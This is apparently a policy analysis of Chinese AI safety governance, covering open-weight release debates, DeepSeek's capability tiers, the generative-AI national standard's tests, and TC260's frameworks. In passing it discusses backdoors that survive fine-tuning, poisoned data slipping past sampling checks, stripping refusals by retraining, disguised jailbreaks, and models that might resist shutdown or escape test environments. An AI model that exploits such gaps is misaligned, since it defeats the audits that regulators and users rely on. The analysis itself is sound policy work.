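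Open weights also reveal less than the framework's term "open-source" suggests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses that term only when developers also release their training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition requires, so users can run and alter these models but can't check what they were trained on.

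### Two risks and one countermeasure

The preface to Framework 2.0 credits efficient open models with greatly lowering the barrier to using AI, China Daily (2025) reported. The framework then lists two risks of such models. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open-weight models, which the government had generally supported.

One risk is that a defect in a base model spreads to everything built on it. A base model is a general model that other organizations adapt, usually by training it a little further on their own data. This extra training changes the weights only slightly, so a backdoor can survive it. If a hospital, a bank and a court all adapt the same base model, an attacker who knows the backdoor may be able to use it against all three. Each may also assume somebody else has tested the model.

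Ordinary software has the same problem, but its developers can usually release a small patch. The developer of a base model can publish a corrected version, but the hospital then has to repeat its own training and testing. The hospital also has to learn about the defect first, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses the model.

The other risk is that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Building a capable model from scratch costs far more than most criminals can afford. Retraining an existing one to answer harmful requests is much cheaper, because the model already has the knowledge and only its refusals need to be removed.

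For both risks, the drafters propose only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying" but consider it significant that the drafters acknowledged the misuse of open models at all.

The countermeasure could help with inherited defects. Testers could try the same attacks on a base model and on several products built on it, record which flaws survive, and warn the companies affected. But it does almost nothing about malicious models, because a criminal's model works as he wants and he won't submit it for assessment. Useful measures against such models would have to come before the developer releases the base model. For instance, the developer could retrain its own model for harmful purposes and see how dangerous it becomes.

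Researchers are also trying to make open models resist harmful retraining. AI Safety in China describes Chinese work on models that become useless in general if someone retrains them for harm, and on methods that erase dangerous knowledge so that retraining can't bring it back. The researchers report better results than with earlier methods, but success on a standard test offers limited reassurance, because a criminal can try techniques the researchers didn't and has no time limit.

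### How far open models are behind

A malicious model can be only about as capable as its base model, so the danger depends on how capable open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they lag behind the best closed models. Raschka took an open model's score on an index of general ability and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

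On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

In Raschka's figures, the gap widened and then narrowed. On the day each model's weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. After K3.1 Pro's release, the gap grew by a day every day.

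Mozilla's figures are clearer evidence of convergence. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this projection is very uncertain because a single strong closed model could change it.

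All of these numbers depend on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. A general score can also hide differences between subjects. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyberattacks in July 2026. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released.

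A closed model's safeguards keep a dangerous ability from the public for some months, after which a model with similar abilities is likely to be available for download. For safety policy, the approximate length of this delay matters more than the exact figure.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue first that it widens access to AI. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, found that DeepSeek's early models appealed to users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even if they were not always the best. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases by pointing a phone at a leaf, with no signal. In China, Wu (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* that DeepSeek had weakened the dominance of those who own the most advanced computing power and had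 let every industry deploy AI as it needed.

Access is a strong argument for releasing the weights of most models, but a weak one for the most capable ones. The farmers' model is small enough to fit on a phone, and nobody proposes to ban it. If most users only need a model that is "good enough", they would lose fairly little by waiting a few months for the weights of the most capable models.

Developers have a commercial reason to release weights soon. Three days after introducing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Moonshot could have got much the same help by licensing K3 to a few hosting companies, but it would have had to choose and supervise them.

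Supporters also argue that openness improves safety, because outsiders can examine a model and build protections for it. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy on releasing weights, and adds that security teams can run an open model locally. This is valuable to a bank that can't send its code to another company for checking. But when outsiders find a flaw, somebody still has to repair it in every copy. Without the training data, outsiders may also miss a backdoor that a few poisoned documents created.

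Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, observes that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that people who build on it might think better of China. An article in Lawfare describes a contest over whose models others will build on. It predicts that no country will win outright, because users deliberately avoid depending on one supplier, but suggests that a position becomes stronger if held for long enough. Wide adoption also carries a political risk, since a major attack using a Chinese model would damage the goodwill earned through openness.

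### The case for limits on the strongest models

Critics of unrestricted release point out that nobody can take published weights back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight advanced AI, concludes that developers should therefore open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. Supporters can accept that release is irreversible and still argue that releasing a model changes little if an equally capable one is already available.

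Critics add that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily, as Hedlin notes. Methods for resisting harmful retraining may eventually make this harder, but for now a developer should assume that some users will succeed.

Models without safeguards can now do serious harm. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which rivalled leading American models at carrying out tasks on its own and cost about half as much to run. Security researchers worried that it would make advanced hacking much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, but they have the harder job because a hospital has to close every serious hole to keep out an attacker who needs only one. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get the model first.

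Finally, limits are useful only if they keep the ability from attackers, and another developer may release what the first withholds. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Still, judging by Raschka's numbers, Chinese restraint would probably have some effect. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models stronger than Ergo, the best downloadable model in early December would have been 177 days behind instead of 93. The additional delay of about twelve weeks would be useful for repairing software but much too short to count as prevention.

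The arguments for and against open release are mostly compatible. Someone can favour it for nearly all models and still want limits on the few that would give attackers a substantial new ability. The hard part is deciding which models to limit and who should make that choice.

### Chinese experts and officials on where to draw the line

A 2025 article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts takes this middle position. Its authors include Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, and Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two proposals for a Chinese AI law. According to AI Safety in China, they argue that Chinese regulation encourages innovation because it focuses on companies that provide AI services and exempts research and the open-sourcing of models.

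The exemption makes sense for a chatbot's everyday output, since the company that offers the chatbot to the public is best placed to control that output. It works poorly for extreme misuse, because a criminal can run a model privately without offering a service to the public. In that case, the developer's decision to release the weights may be the last chance to prevent the harm.

The article recognises that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and suggests "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones. It also urges Chinese developers to show more evidence that their safety measures work. These positions are notable because employees of two companies with popular open models signed the article, although "more cautious" could mean anything from an extra test to a ban.

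Officials have not settled the matter either. The Wire China reported that in a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged support for open-source AI, calling the moment a "rare, historic opportunity", but also warned about AI's rapid advance. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider the risk of those models unacceptable. Analysts quoted that month by Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought regulation might change soon. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for different models.

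On 30 September, the newsletter AI Safety in China published an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open-sourcing its best models, under a headline about whether doing so was safe. The following month, it reported on AI export controls, which it described as "not the end of open weight".

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a compromise in August 2026, announcing that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from further training.

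During the delay, Z.ai and selected security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

A two-week delay leaves time to run many tests, strengthen some refusals and warn software makers about urgent flaws, but thousands of hospitals and small businesses could hardly install the repairs that quickly. Once the weights are public, attackers can also remove the refusals that Z.ai has strengthened. A delay therefore works best if its length depends on what the testers find. Announcing a date in advance creates pressure to release the model even if the test results are bad.

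### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes release depend on a model's abilities. The company now approves a hosted service and the publication of weights separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tests a model without the service's filters before publishing any weights. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a tier in each area, because a model with a mediocre overall score could still be the most dangerous in one of them.

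| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
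| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

This goes much further than the countermeasure in Framework 2.0, because before anyone can download the model, DeepSeek examines what malicious users could do with it. It also answers the supporters' question about what a release adds, since an L1 model gives criminals little they couldn't already get.

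However, the comparison allows the least cautious developer to lower the requirements for everyone who follows such a policy. For example, DeepSeek might have an L2 model that is better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model. If a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard evaluation, although it is as dangerous as before. Only the red lines set a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release.

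Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. This distinction is sensible for a hosted service but less reassuring once the weights are public, because someone can retrain a harmless model to use abilities it otherwise wouldn't use.

Much depends on the people who apply the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with profit.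 Outsiders can download the weights and repeat the tests, but only after the model is released.

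## What companies are legally required to do

DeepSeek set its three tiers itself and can change them, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment, register the service and label what the model generates. Regulators can suspend the service if the company doesn't comply. Framework 2.0 recommends many of the same precautions but imposes none of these duties.

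### Laws, regulations, standards and guidance

Chinese rules on AI come in four kinds of document, with very different legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | What it can compel | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | General duties, and the penalties regulators may impose | Fines, closure of a service or, for crimes, prosecution |
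| Regulation | The CAC, often with other agencies | The 2023 measures on generative AI | Specific duties, such as registration | Warnings, orders to correct a fault, suspension, and penalties under the laws |
| National standard | The state bodies for market regulation and standards | The 2025 standard for generative AI services | Compliance, if the standard is mandatory | Failing an assessment that the company needs to pass |
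| Guidance | TC260 or its secretariat | Framework 2.0 | Nothing | Awkward questions from regulators or customers |

Strictly speaking, the CAC's measures are departmental rules, which rank below the regulations of the State Council, but companies have to obey both.

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (coded "GB") or recommended ("GB/T"). The standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET has translated, is recommended, so a company doesn't break the law merely by missing one of its targets. But it is meant to support registration, testing and evaluation, and officials need some benchmark to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough. In practice, a company that ignores the standard may never get to launch its product.

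Version 3.0 of the framework is TC260 guidance, like the two earlier versions, and nobody can fine a company for disregarding it. Press reports can blur the difference between guidance and regulation. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government issued" version 3.0, which makes it sound like a regulation.

### What a public chatbot provider has to do

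The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Under the measures, a company that launches a general chatbot is responsible for the chatbot's output as a producer of online content. The company must use training data from lawful sources, respect copyright, protect what users type and handle complaints. The output must also uphold "core socialist values". If the company finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service.

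Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any general chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and register. A company with its own model must complete a full filing (*bei'an*, 备案). One that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler registration (*dengji*, 登记) with the local internet regulator. A filing works much like a licence in practice, although formally it only informs the regulator, because officials review the application and the company waits for their acceptance before opening the service to the public.

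Since September 2025, separate measures and a mandatory standard have also required labels on AI-generated content. Some labels can be seen or heard, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. Others are hidden in the file's metadata and identify the provider. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and warn their users. A provider may supply an image without the visible label if a user asks, but it must first explain that the user is responsible for labelling the image, and it must keep a record for at least six months. That record could help the police trace a deepfake if the fraudster used a registered service and gave his real name.

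### The 31 risks in the national standard

The standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. It names 31 risks in five groups, and an appendix sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The table adds up those minimums.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions | Share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 | 35% |
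| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 | 12% |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 | 4% |

The whole question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

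The list is narrower than Framework 2.0's and has no separate entries for weapons knowledge, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making nerve gas might still count as content that endangers people's health or that another law prohibits, but no rule requires companies to include any questions about them.

### Checks on training data

A provider must sample each source of training data, such as a website or a public dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider can't use that source. This term covers the first four groups of risks, so it includes defamation and copyright violations as well as political content. The provider must then filter all the remaining data before training.

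The appendix suggests two checks on the result. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

Samples of this size can easily miss poisoned data. If an attacker has poisoned one document in 10,000, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 67% chance of containing none of the poisoned ones. Even if a reader found one, the dataset would still pass. To address sabotage, the standard separately requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and repair any they find. It sets no pass mark for these inspections, and the suggested assessment only checks for a technical plan and inspection records.

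Providers also need consent to train on personal information, and separate consent if that information is sensitive. Workers who label training examples can't review their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. Providers that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard doesn't define "reasonably."

### Tests and pass marks

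At least 90% of a model's answers to the test questions must be free of all 31 risks. Human testers judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before further processing, so an external filter that deletes bad answers shouldn't help a model pass. On this reading, DeepSeek's R1 would have to pass without the second model that withdraws answers in the company's service.

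A model could avoid every risk by refusing every question, so there are two more tests. One uses questions that the model should refuse, with a suggested pass mark of at least 95% refusals. The other uses questions that it should answer, with refusals limited to 5%, and must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions Chinese history would fail, but its answers must also avoid the forbidden content in the first group.

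The 90% mark is an average, so a model can pass while failing completely on one risk. Suppose a company's question bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism. A model that gave a harmful answer to all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail completely on three risks of that size and still score 92.5%. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this.

Companies also compile their own question banks, which gives them a reason to write easy questions. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods with harder questions. The 90% mark and the 5% limit on bad data sources are in the main text of the standard, but the figures for refusals and filtered data appear only in an appendix "for reference". A lenient inspector could therefore accept a somewhat lower refusal rate.

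The standard is more practical than the framework in how it handles updates. It calls for monthly updates to the question banks and weekly updates to a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, while TC260 revises the framework only once a year. Providers also have to repeat their safety assessment after an important update to the model.

### What the standard requires against malicious prompts

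Providers must continuously monitor what users enter to prevent "malicious input attacks". The standard's examples are injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. Jailbreaks fit this description, but the suggested assessment consists of reading documents and logs, and does not require anyone to attack the model and measure how often the attacks succeed.

Providers must also announce that they will suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal material or do so a set number of times in one day. This could stop someone who tries one jailbreak after another, but each provider sets that number, and its detection system must recognise the disguised requests.

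The duty to refuse covers only questions that are "obviously" extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and a good jailbreak isn't obvious. Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe, for example, blocked nearly all openly harmful requests but only about 40% of disguised ones. It would pass the 95% refusal test if every question were open. Even if it refused every open question, it would fail once more than about one question in twelve was disguised. The standard allows companies to include disguised questions but doesn't require any.

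### Whom the rules exempt

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Under these measures, a hospital can run an internal assistant for its doctors without registering it, and a laboratory can train a very powerful model without telling the CAC, as long as the model is only used internally. A developer that only publishes a model's weights doesn't have to register the model or tell the CAC either.

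Services offered only abroad are also exempt. If the Hangzhou start-up launched its chatbot only in Brazil, it wouldn't have to pass the Chinese content tests. But a foreign chatbot that reaches users in mainland China has to comply, and the CAC can have other agencies block it if it doesn't.

An exempt company still has to obey China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Regulators have yet to sort out how these laws overlap with the AI rules. Wang Zhiwei, the official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that requirements and technical tools for risks that span AI, data security and personal information still needed strengthening.

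The standard for generative AI services also covers models that run on phones or other devices, and requires security updates whenever the device goes online.

### How guidance has become a requirement

The national standard began as guidance. According to notes in CSET's translation, it is based on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and a draft standard followed in May. The state issued the final text in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

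A voluntary TC260 practice guide from 2023 described how to label AI-generated content, and labels became compulsory in 2025. Companies that had already followed the guide had much less work to do that year, which is a good commercial reason to read such documents early.

AI Safety in China (2025) noted that TC260's January 2025 draft plan for standards included frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models. The committee later set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. In early 2026, AI Safety in China called the group's release of an updated plan a key near-term indicator, so even the list of future standards was still unsettled a year after the draft.

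On 22 September 2025, a week after the launch of Framework 2.0, TC260 published voluntary guidelines for emergencies involving AI. According to AI Safety in China, they explain how to classify, grade and respond to incidents, but don't explicitly address frontier risks. A common scale helps a company and a regulator agree quickly on whether a leak of patient records, for example, is a routine fault or a crisis. If officials later make it compulsory to report serious AI incidents, they will already have a definition of "serious" to start from.

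In January 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft guide on the safe use of AI applications, part of a series of "practice guides" meant to publicise standards and help organisations apply them. Its listed drafters include bodies under the health, education and emergency management ministries, two of China's largest banks, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The first three people named, Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, also head the list of drafters of the 2025 national standard. When the same specialists write both the advice and the standards, wording can easily pass between the two. The guide covers general principles, but TC260's later call for drafters in finance, healthcare and broadcasting suggests that versions for specific sectors will follow.

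The revised Cybersecurity Law contains a clause on AI, but the newsletter AI Safety in China calls it mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers. The clause also doesn't address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The newsletter describes the clause as typical of China's approach of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

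Regulators have been stricter on human-like AI. The final rules ban AI partners for minors but still encourage companion services in principle, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. This could lead to one comprehensive law or to more clauses in existing ones. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing AI development.

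Most of the guidance that has become mandatory so far concerns what AI systems tell or show people. No comparable rule yet requires companies to test models for weapons knowledge or loss of control before launch. Both subjects appear in the framework and the plans for standards, and such testing may also become mandatory, but at the current pace AI could change a lot if that takes twenty months.

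### Version 3.0 of September 2026

Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that drafted version 3.0. CNCERT/CC led the work on version 2.0. Like version 2.0, the new version classifies risks, then proposes technical measures, and then adds measures for government and industry. It also keeps the five principles, the three risk categories, the grading scheme and the appendix on trustworthy AI.

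Most of the additions concern AI that can take actions. TC260 lists four risks of agents, involving their identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, the tools they call, and memory. For example, an attacker might steal an agent's credentials, or plant false information in its memory so that it makes bad decisions weeks later. Four more entries cover robots and other AI with a physical body, including the risk that one faulty machine spreads an error to the rest of its group.

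TC260 had already studied the subject of these entries in a 90-page report on agents, published earlier in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the report identified eleven threats and matched them with countermeasures. It mostly covered everyday dangers such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The application risks now include a separate group for cyberattacks. TC260 warns that defences built on fixed rules and known examples may fail against attacks that adapt automatically. It also describes agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate goal. Refusing a request can stop a criminal who asks for malicious code, but it may not prevent these attacks, because the agent's task may contain nothing to refuse.

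One new entry among the inherent risks covers synthetic data, or AI-generated training material. Models trained on too much of it can lose rare information and accumulate errors. Another new entry covers false statements about real people.

Framework 2.0 also gives jailbreaking a clearer place. Under "injection attacks", TC260 describes attackers who use malicious instructions or crafted inputs to make a model bypass its guardrails and produce illegal information. A neighbouring entry covers inadequate safety training, which leaves a model's understanding of its own rules weak. Because the framework lists both as inherent risks of models, a hospital that buys a chatbot now has better grounds for expecting its supplier to deal with jailbreaks. However, the injection entry still mixes jailbreaking with prompt injection, and the only harmful output it mentions is illegal information, which could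 include answers to disguised questions about a banned book as well as help with a virus.

The framework drops few subjects from the 2024 version. Adversarial attacks and model tampering, which had separate entries in 2024, now come under injection attacks. The framework still emphasizes promoting innovation, which TC260 calls the "first priority" in the introduction to its principles, and the section on regulatory sandboxes fits this aim. According to CCTV News, companies are mainly responsible for safety and should build it into every stage from a product's design to its withdrawal.

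Version 3.0 is more specific about the institutions for international cooperation. TC260 wants to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, and hopes for a widely accepted global framework soon. Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that such an organisation would represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC concentrated on domestic rules. The framework also still accuses "individual countries" of maliciously cutting off AI supply chains, a complaint about American export controls.

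Foreign observers read the framework partly as diplomacy. Concordia AI's brief 29, published in AI Safety in China on 23 September, examined what the framework revealed ahead of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published on the day of the release, observed that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers had warned about. That is evidence of a shared concern, but agreeing on how to inspect each other's models would be much harder.

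### Political censorship and technical safety

Critics object that much of what China calls AI safety is political censorship, and the national standard is good evidence for this. Its list of safety risks includes subversion and harm to the "national image", and at least 400 questions in every company's question bank must cover the category that contains them. Some risks in that category, such as terrorism, would worry regulators anywhere, but a chatbot that accurately describes a suppressed protest does not harm anyone in the way that a wrong dose of medicine does.

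The priorities affect what companies work on. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in China's AI industry focus mainly on practical matters such as model registration, content compliance, copyright and American chip restrictions. That is sensible given the rules they face. A start-up with three safety engineers will assign them to the issues that determine whether it can launch, and weapons knowledge isn't among the named risks.

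The first concern is the training data. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe as a distraction and writes that China's leaders are thinking about how AI can help build a country guided by Xi Jinping's ideology. Cowhig has also translated material on an official Chinese training corpus, under a title about keeping the data "ideologically pure". A model trained this way may be unreliable on political subjects even when it passes every safety test. The standard also asks for answers that agree with both scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The two usually coincide, but where they conflict, learning to prefer the accepted answer makes a model a worse scientific assistant.

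The system built for censorship can also serve other purposes. Question banks, pass marks, limits on wrongful refusals and new tests after each update would work just as well for requests about nerve gas as for requests about separatism. Providers already have staff who monitor users and a procedure for suspending them, and regulators can already keep a model off the market. Many countries that worry more about weapons than about political speech have no such system. Some Chinese experts quoted by Geopolitechs ask why the United States, which lacks a basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on AI safety.

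The standard already covers some conventional technical safety, including the search for backdoors and the security of the software used to build models. CAICT's tests show how regulators might add other kinds. Its first AI Safety Benchmark, in 2024, covered content, adversarial and application safety. AI Safety in China reports that Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT kept the old tests alongside the new ones, and the optimists expect regulators to do the same.

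This argument is convincing for misuse by ordinary users of public chatbots. Regulators could add weapons knowledge as a 32nd risk with 50 questions, some of them disguised, and companies would know exactly what to do. The new risk would need its own pass mark, because under the present average a model that answered all 50 questions would lose about 2.4 percentage points and could still register.

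These requirements are much less suited to loss of control than to banned content. A human tester can judge from a single answer whether a model has insulted a martyr, but has to watch an agent through a long task to find out whether it resists shutdown, and a list of 10,000 keywords doesn't help with that. The Chinese rules also take effect too late, when a company offers a service to the public. A model could copy itself or break out of a test environment months earlier, inside a laboratory that the rules exempt.

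## International trust and the global expansion of Chinese AI

A company that offers its chatbot only outside China doesn't have to register it or pass the Chinese content tests, so foreign customers must judge for themselves whether to trust the product. Framework 2.0 could help a Chinese company win their trust. Official statements don't go so far as to describe the document as part of an effort to sell Chinese AI abroad, though it is easy to read it that way.

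### Whether expansion is an official aim

According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 describes version 1.0 as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023, and to promote "coordinated efforts" on AI safety among governments. Geopolitechs reports that Framework 2.0 also calls for global rules on AI through the United Nations, the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil.

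In the CAC's announcement, an official from CNCERT/CC says the framework will advance cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms" and promote "the inclusive sharing of technological achievements worldwide". China Daily reported the same statement. Sharing could mean selling products or publishing model weights, but the official doesn't mention exports or Chinese companies. Lin also writes about benefits for other countries in Science and Technology Daily, referring to the fair distribution of "development opportunities" around the world.

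Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor, goes a little further, saying in Jiang's account that the framework supports the healthy development of China's AI sector and offers "a China solution" to global AI governance. Jiang doesn't report that Hong or Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher, said the framework should win foreign customers.

Foreign analysts connect Chinese AI policy with global expansion, but mostly write about open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation describes support for such models as a national strategy that hedges against American chip controls, helps Chinese chipmakers and brings Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly links cheap, open models to China's diplomacy and its attempt to set rules for others.

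None of these official statements names support for Chinese companies abroad as an aim of Framework 2.0, so this is an interpretation. It is plausible because the government promotes Chinese AI abroad in other ways. TC260 comes closer to stating this aim in version 3.0, where the fifth principle includes promoting the trustworthy use of AI worldwide, though this could apply to AI from any country.

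### How the framework might help companies abroad

Whatever its authors intended, the framework might still help Chinese companies. The argument has four steps:

1. Distrust keeps some foreign customers and governments from using Chinese AI.
2. A visible system of safety measures reduces that distrust.
3. The framework's measures match what foreign regulators ask for.
4. A company that follows the framework therefore finds it easier to enter foreign markets.

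Each step is partly true, but the argument works much better for some customers than for others.

### Where distrust limits Chinese AI

Government restrictions on DeepSeek are the clearest evidence of distrust of Chinese AI. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices the following month, citing national security. In South Korea, new downloads of the app stopped in February while the privacy regulator examined it, and resumed in April.

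These governments were worried about personal data and the security of official systems, and jailbreaking had little to do with their decisions. Version 1.0 of the framework had been public for about five months by then, but it evidently didn't reassure them.

Many other customers seem to have little hesitation about using Chinese models, as the rush to subscribe to Kimi K3 showed. Chatham House reports that the model ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists openness among the most important factors when people choose a model, along with performance on the tasks they need. A programmer who wants a cheap model for writing software may never ask which safety guidance its developer follows.

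Open weights also let a model spread where people distrust its developer. Lawfare lists censorship and the flow of sensitive data to Beijing among the main subjects of debate about open models. The table shows how much these and two other common concerns depend on how a customer uses a model.

| Concern | Service that the Chinese company runs | Weights on the customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|
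| Chinese authorities might obtain the data | The data go to the company, possibly in China | The data stay with the customer |
| Answers might follow Chinese political rules | Possible | Possible unless someone retrains the model |
| The model might contain a backdoor | Possible | Possible |
| Sanctions or export rules might end access | The service can stop at any time | Existing copies keep working, but updates may stop |

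A bank in Jakarta that installs a Chinese model on its own computers has to build its own filters and can't be sure that the model has no backdoor. But it doesn't have to trust what the developer says about handling data, which was the concern behind the Italian and South Korean cases. Distrust therefore limits Chinese apps and hosted services more than it limits Chinese models.

Some foreign opposition has nothing to do with safety. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale "distillation" of American models, which means training a model on their output, Lawfare reported. Kratsios called it theft of American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Following the framework's recommendations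 would not resolve the accusation against Moonshot.

### Whether a safety system reduces distrust

A public list of risks and precautions can help a customer who fears a careless developer. For example, a hospital in Nairobi that is considering a Chinese diagnostic system could use the English text of Framework 2.0 to ask the supplier for its logs, its procedure for returning to an earlier model and its checks on third-party tools. Vague answers would be a good reason to consider another supplier. The hospital could do this without trusting the Chinese government.

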